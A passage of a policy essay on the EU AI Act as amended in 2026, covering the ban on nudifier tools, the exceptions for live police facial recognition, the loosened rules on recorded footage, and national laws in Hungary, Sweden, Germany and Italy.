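The group's main gain was a ban on "nudifiers", tools that make fake nude or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban came from a Greens/EFA amendment. It has applied since 2 December 2026, along with a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Providers may not sell a system intended for such images, or one that can foreseeably produce them and lacks adequate safeguards. Gregorová, who had voted against the Act in 2024, negotiated the amending law for the group with van Sparrentak and said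 she was proud of the ban.

MEPs approved the amending law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament. That day, in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026), van Sparrentak said the group had turned an attempt to weaken the rules into "a Green win especially for women and children". The nudifier ban is a substantial addition to the Act, but it protects people from a different harm than the postponed duties do. If a high-risk system helps assess an asylum seeker's application in early 2027, the applicant gains nothing from the ban and lacks protections that the original Act would have provided by then.

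## Live facial recognition: the exceptions and the argument over them

The final AI Act bans live identification by police in public places, but each country can pass a law permitting it for three purposes. On 9 December 2023 the European Parliament described these as targeted searches for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, the prevention of a "specific and present" terrorist threat, and searches for people suspected of certain crimes. Police would need a judge's authorisation beforehand, and each use would be limited in time and place.

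The enacted text is wider in some respects. It adds missing people to the first purpose, whether or not anyone suspects a crime. The second purpose now also covers an imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, and a terrorist threat only has to be "foreseeable", according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of *Article 5*. The third purpose covers 16 kinds of offence, including murder, rape and armed robbery, but only where national law sets a maximum sentence of at least four years, instead of the Commission's three.

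### A robbery suspect at the station

Suppose a man with a gun robs a jeweller's shop. Police know his name and have a good photograph, and an informant tells them he plans to leave the city by train at the weekend. The police want to use the cameras at the main station to compare every passing face with his.

Police can use live facial recognition only if their country has a law that permits it. Without one, the ban applies in full, however serious the crime. The law must also cover the crime in question. The Act's list includes robbery only if it is armed or organised, so a live search for a man who grabbed jewellery alone and without a weapon would be illegal.

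The European Union's *Article 5* (2024) also requires the search to be "strictly necessary". If police know where the man is sleeping, they can arrest him there without scanning thousands of travellers. Under the limits on time and place, the tip is a good reason to scan one station for one weekend, but not every station in the country until someone finds him.

Before using live facial recognition, the police must assess how it may affect people's rights and register the system in an EU database. They must then ask for permission from a judge or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an emergency, they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. They can also register the system later, but they must still complete the impact assessment first. If the judge or authority refuses permission, the police must stop immediately and delete everything the search has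 produced.

The Act forbids decisions with adverse legal effects based solely on the system's output, so the police can't arrest someone on an alert alone. An officer has to check whether the person flagged is the suspect. The police must also notify the data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act.

Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, thought this last safeguard was weak. He objected in Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act* (February 2024) that police need not send the notification when they apply for permission. The supervisors may therefore hear of a search only after it has ended, which would leave the judge as the only outside check while the cameras are running. They also may not get to see sensitive operational data.

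### The group's essay before the vote

Greens/EFA's *Protecting Privacy*, an essay written between the governments' agreement on the text in February 2024 and Parliament's vote on 13 March, blamed the member states for the loss of the full ban. It said the group's negotiators had fought for the ban "throughout the trilogues" but met resistance from governments. This describes the governments' position fairly, but omits that Parliament's own rapporteurs had reportedly offered exceptions before the final round.

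The essay lists the safeguards the negotiators obtained: authorisation, limits on time and place, the impact assessment, and "registration of each use in a public database". The group got the last one wrong, because police have to register the system rather than each search, and their section of the database is not public.

The group said that, under the exceptions, each country would still decide whether to allow live identification, as it had before the Act. No country had yet passed a law to introduce it. The group promised to fight any plans to do so "regardless of their conformity with the AI Act" and said that opponents should challenge any such law in court. It believed that fundamental rights already prohibit biometric mass surveillance, so a national law could meet every condition in Article 5 and still be illegal.

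Greens/EFA also took credit for a clarification that countries may set stricter conditions than the Act does. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties likewise told Silicon Republic on 13 February 2024 that countries could choose a full ban. But MEPs do not vote on national police laws, so the group could campaign against them but would have to leave any votes to Green parties in the national parliaments.

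### Breyer's dissent

The group's essay presents Patrick Breyer, along with Lagodinsky and van Sparrentak, as one of the group's voices on privacy, but Breyer opposed the Act. In February 2024, Silicon Republic quoted him calling it "an instruction manual for governments to roll out biometric mass surveillance". The essay attributes the same worry to "some", who feared that the conditions would make live identification look legitimate and make it politically difficult to oppose the practice in general.

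Breyer also repeated an argument he had made against the Council's text in 2022, this time adding a figure. In *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*, a press release from early 2024, he said that over 6,000 people were wanted on European arrest warrants for the offences listed in the Act. A European arrest warrant is a request from a judicial authority in one EU country for the others to arrest someone and hand them over. Breyer concluded that governments could use these warrants to justify placing any public space in Europe under permanent surveillance.

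It is unclear exactly what the figure counts. Breyer used the present tense, as if 6,000 people were then at large, but the group's essay gives the figure for "2021 alone". A count for one year can differ a lot from the number still at large, because police catch some suspects within weeks and never find others. The figure also leaves out suspects wanted only in their own country, and police can apply to search for them too, so the number of possible targets could be well above 6,000.

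There are enough suspects for Breyer's scenario. Spread evenly over the 27 member states, 6,000 people would be about 220 per country. If police in one country got permission to scan the capital's main station for twelve of them, for one month each in turn, the cameras would run all year.

But the police would have to show each time why they needed to scan that station in that month for that person. An arrest warrant doesn't show that someone is likely to walk through a particular station. A judge who took the conditions seriously would refuse most of these applications, so Breyer's claim is too strong as a reading of the law. It is more plausible as a warning about judges who approve applications routinely. The Act sets no maximum length for a search and no limit on the number of consecutive searches at the same place.

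### The change to the rules on recorded footage

The biggest change after the announcement was to the rules on retrospective identification. On 9 December 2023 the European Parliament said police would use it "strictly" to search for a person convicted or suspected of a serious crime.

The limit to serious crimes disappeared when officials wrote up the text over the following weeks. Under the final Act, police can search recordings for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence. They need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority, which they can request up to 48 hours after starting. They need no authorisation to identify an unknown suspect for the first time if objective facts link that person to the offence. For example, a detective can run a robber's face from a shop's footage through a police database without authorisation.

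Hahn, who had negotiated the deal for Renew, was the first to protest. Table.Media's *AI Act: The hard-fought compromise is at risk* reported on 12 January 2024 that she found it "unspeakable" that the Spanish presidency had produced a text departing from the trilogue agreement on crucial points.

After the written text leaked, Breyer complained in the same press release as his warrant argument that the law now allowed facial recognition for petty offences and fell short of Parliament's announcement. He said that cities could use it to drive out homeless people for trespassing, as had happened in Como, Italy, and that police could use it to prosecute graffiti sprayers or identify demonstrators, as they had after the G20 summit in Hamburg. He was right that the final rule does not exclude such uses if the conduct is a crime under national law, though other laws, including EU data protection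 law, may still restrict them.

The Reclaim Your Face coalition made a broader criticism in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance*. It wrote that the limit on retrospective searches would have been a real win for Parliament, "amid so much ground given up on biometrics", but that governments had forced Parliament to delete it, with France reportedly leading the push ahead of the Paris Olympics. It objected that a vague link to the "threat" of a crime could now be enough to justify a search. The Act does allow searches based on a foreseeable threat of a criminal offence, but it bans untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat, criminal proceedings or a missing person.

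The coalition also blamed Parliament's lead negotiators for failing to stop the governments, whereas the group's essay blamed only the governments. The coalition argued that the EU was legitimising these systems by setting conditions for their use for the first time, while Greens/EFA held that the decision remained with each country. Both descriptions are accurate, and the disagreement is about whether governments would treat the conditions as a limit on using the systems or as encouragement to use them.

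In its essay, the group acknowledged that the restriction of retrospective searches to serious crimes had "regretfully" not made it into the final text. It pointed to the remaining safeguards, which require police to search for a particular person, document each use and send annual reports to the authorities. The 2026 amending law has since given police until December 2027 to comply with these duties.

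### Hungary and the line between live and later

The ban on live identification has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later the European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which are not binding. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the ban requires an assessment of each case.

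On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament passed a law allowing police to use facial recognition to identify and fine people who took part in a banned Pride march. Taking part in a banned march is not among the 16 offences listed in the Act, so no exception could cover a live search for participants. Benifei said the plan breached the Act. A Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that whether it did depended on whether police used the software in real time or afterwards.

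EDRi's *Legal analysis* argued that the Hungarian system counted as real-time identification. Identification after a short delay still counts as real-time, but the Act does not say how long the delay can be. According to Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged*, three civil liberties groups asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings, the procedure for taking a member state to court.

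If the police photographed the marchers and identified them the next day, the ban would probably not protect them. The Act's safeguards for retrospective searches do not apply yet either, so the marchers would have only data protection law to rely on. Benifei thought the Hungarian plan breached that law as well.

Data protection law has had some effect on police elsewhere. *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition*, by the Austrian digital rights group epicenter.works, describes how police compared a photograph from a protest with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation against an innocent person. The group complained, and the authority ruled that the police had acted unlawfully. The ruling came after the harm, which an authorisation requirement is meant to prevent.

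### Sweden and Germany

A little over two years after the group wrote that no country had a law using the Act's exceptions, Sweden passed one. The *Lag om användning av AI-system för ansiktsigenkänning i realtid för brottsbekämpande ändamål* (2026), published in the official gazette Svensk författningssamling, came into force on 1 July 2026. The government proposed it during a wave of gang violence. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* reports that gang shootings had killed 23 bystanders in three years.

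In Sweden, the police could probably scan the station for the armed robber. A prosecutor would apply to a court, and the court's decision would have to name the man and set the purpose, the area and a period of no more than one month. Police must later inform anyone they identify this way, unless secrecy or another exception applies, but they do not have to tell the other travellers whose faces the system compared. A prosecutor, rather than a court, decides on searches meant to prevent a crime or enforce a sentence.

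The Swedish law follows Article 5 closely and refers to its list of offences. That is what Breyer meant by an instruction manual, but Sweden also copied the article's restrictions and in places went further. For example, police can search for a missing person only if they suspect that the person is the victim of a crime. Without the Act, Sweden might have passed a law with fewer limits, or no law at all.

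Germany's change of position is more striking, since its government, which then included the Greens, favoured a ban on live identification in 2023. In July 2026 a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats put live identification powers into a new law on the federal police. The Bundestag voted for the law that month, but too few members were present for the required majority, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*. The law passed at the second attempt on 25 September, as ntv's *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse* (2026) reported, and the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, also consented.

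The German rule would not help police find the jeweller's robber. The rule, set out in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), limits searches to people who pose an urgent danger to the state or to someone's life, people whom police expect to commit terrorist offences, certain victims, and missing people in serious danger. A man who committed a robbery last week is in none of these groups unless he threatens someone's life now.

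A court order lasts at most 72 hours. The court can renew it, but a 30-day search would need ten decisions, compared with one in Sweden. Two trained officers must check each match separately, except in urgent cases, and the police must record the number of false matches. However, the police have up to three months after the court's decision to inform the data protection commissioner, the sort of delay Korff had warned about.

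The federal police work at airports, at railway stations and near the borders, so the power covers places that millions of people pass through. In DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026), Michael Kolain of the Center for Digital Rights and Democracy said that the law "more or less suspends anonymity in public spaces". He also criticised the coalition for adding live identification days before the vote, without a public hearing. Markus Thiel, a law professor at the German Police University, considered such powers basically unproblematic if the rules were well written. Kolain overstates the effect, since the police need a court order for each target, but the cameras do check everyone while a search is running.

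The German Greens voted against the bill in committee, in line with their European group's promise, but they did not oppose reform as such. In a motion (*Entschließungsantrag*) by Mihalic, Emmerich and colleagues (2026), they agreed that the 1994 police law came from a different time.

A German Bundesrat paper, available from the law journal KriPoZ (2026), calls for a similar power for the Federal Criminal Police Office to prevent international terrorism. It cites the Act's exception for threats to life and terrorist attacks. This is stronger evidence for Breyer's prediction than the Swedish law, because the paper calls for a national power to match an exception in the Act.

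### Italy

The Italian government approved a decree on police use of AI on 4 August 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that it allows live identification against specific threats such as terrorism and in searches for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. Police need a public prosecutor's authorisation, which an earlier version of the decree had not required. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reported on 1 October that Italy had put the technology into use.

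Italian police had already tried facial recognition without a secure legal basis. According to IrpiMedia, the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, told the Senate in March 2025 that a system at Rome's Olympic stadium complied with privacy rules. About two months later the data protection authority challenged its use, and his ministry suspended it. The decree could provide the missing legal basis.

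The draft drew criticism before the government approved it. Magenta (2026), in *EU warns Italy over facial recognition*, reported on 31 July that the EU had warned Italy about using AI to monitor citizens. Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, objected that police could get renewable 15-day permits for live identification and could store the faces of everyone at a match, concert or political demonstration for seven days. Police would run the recognition software only if a crime occurred.

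Padella regards the storage as mass surveillance that gets round the Act's bans. The government can reply that police identify nobody until there is a crime to investigate. The search would then be retrospective, so the exceptions for live identification, which took up so much of the negotiation in 2023, would not apply. Someone who attends a peaceful demonstration in Rome would still have their face stored in a police system for a week.
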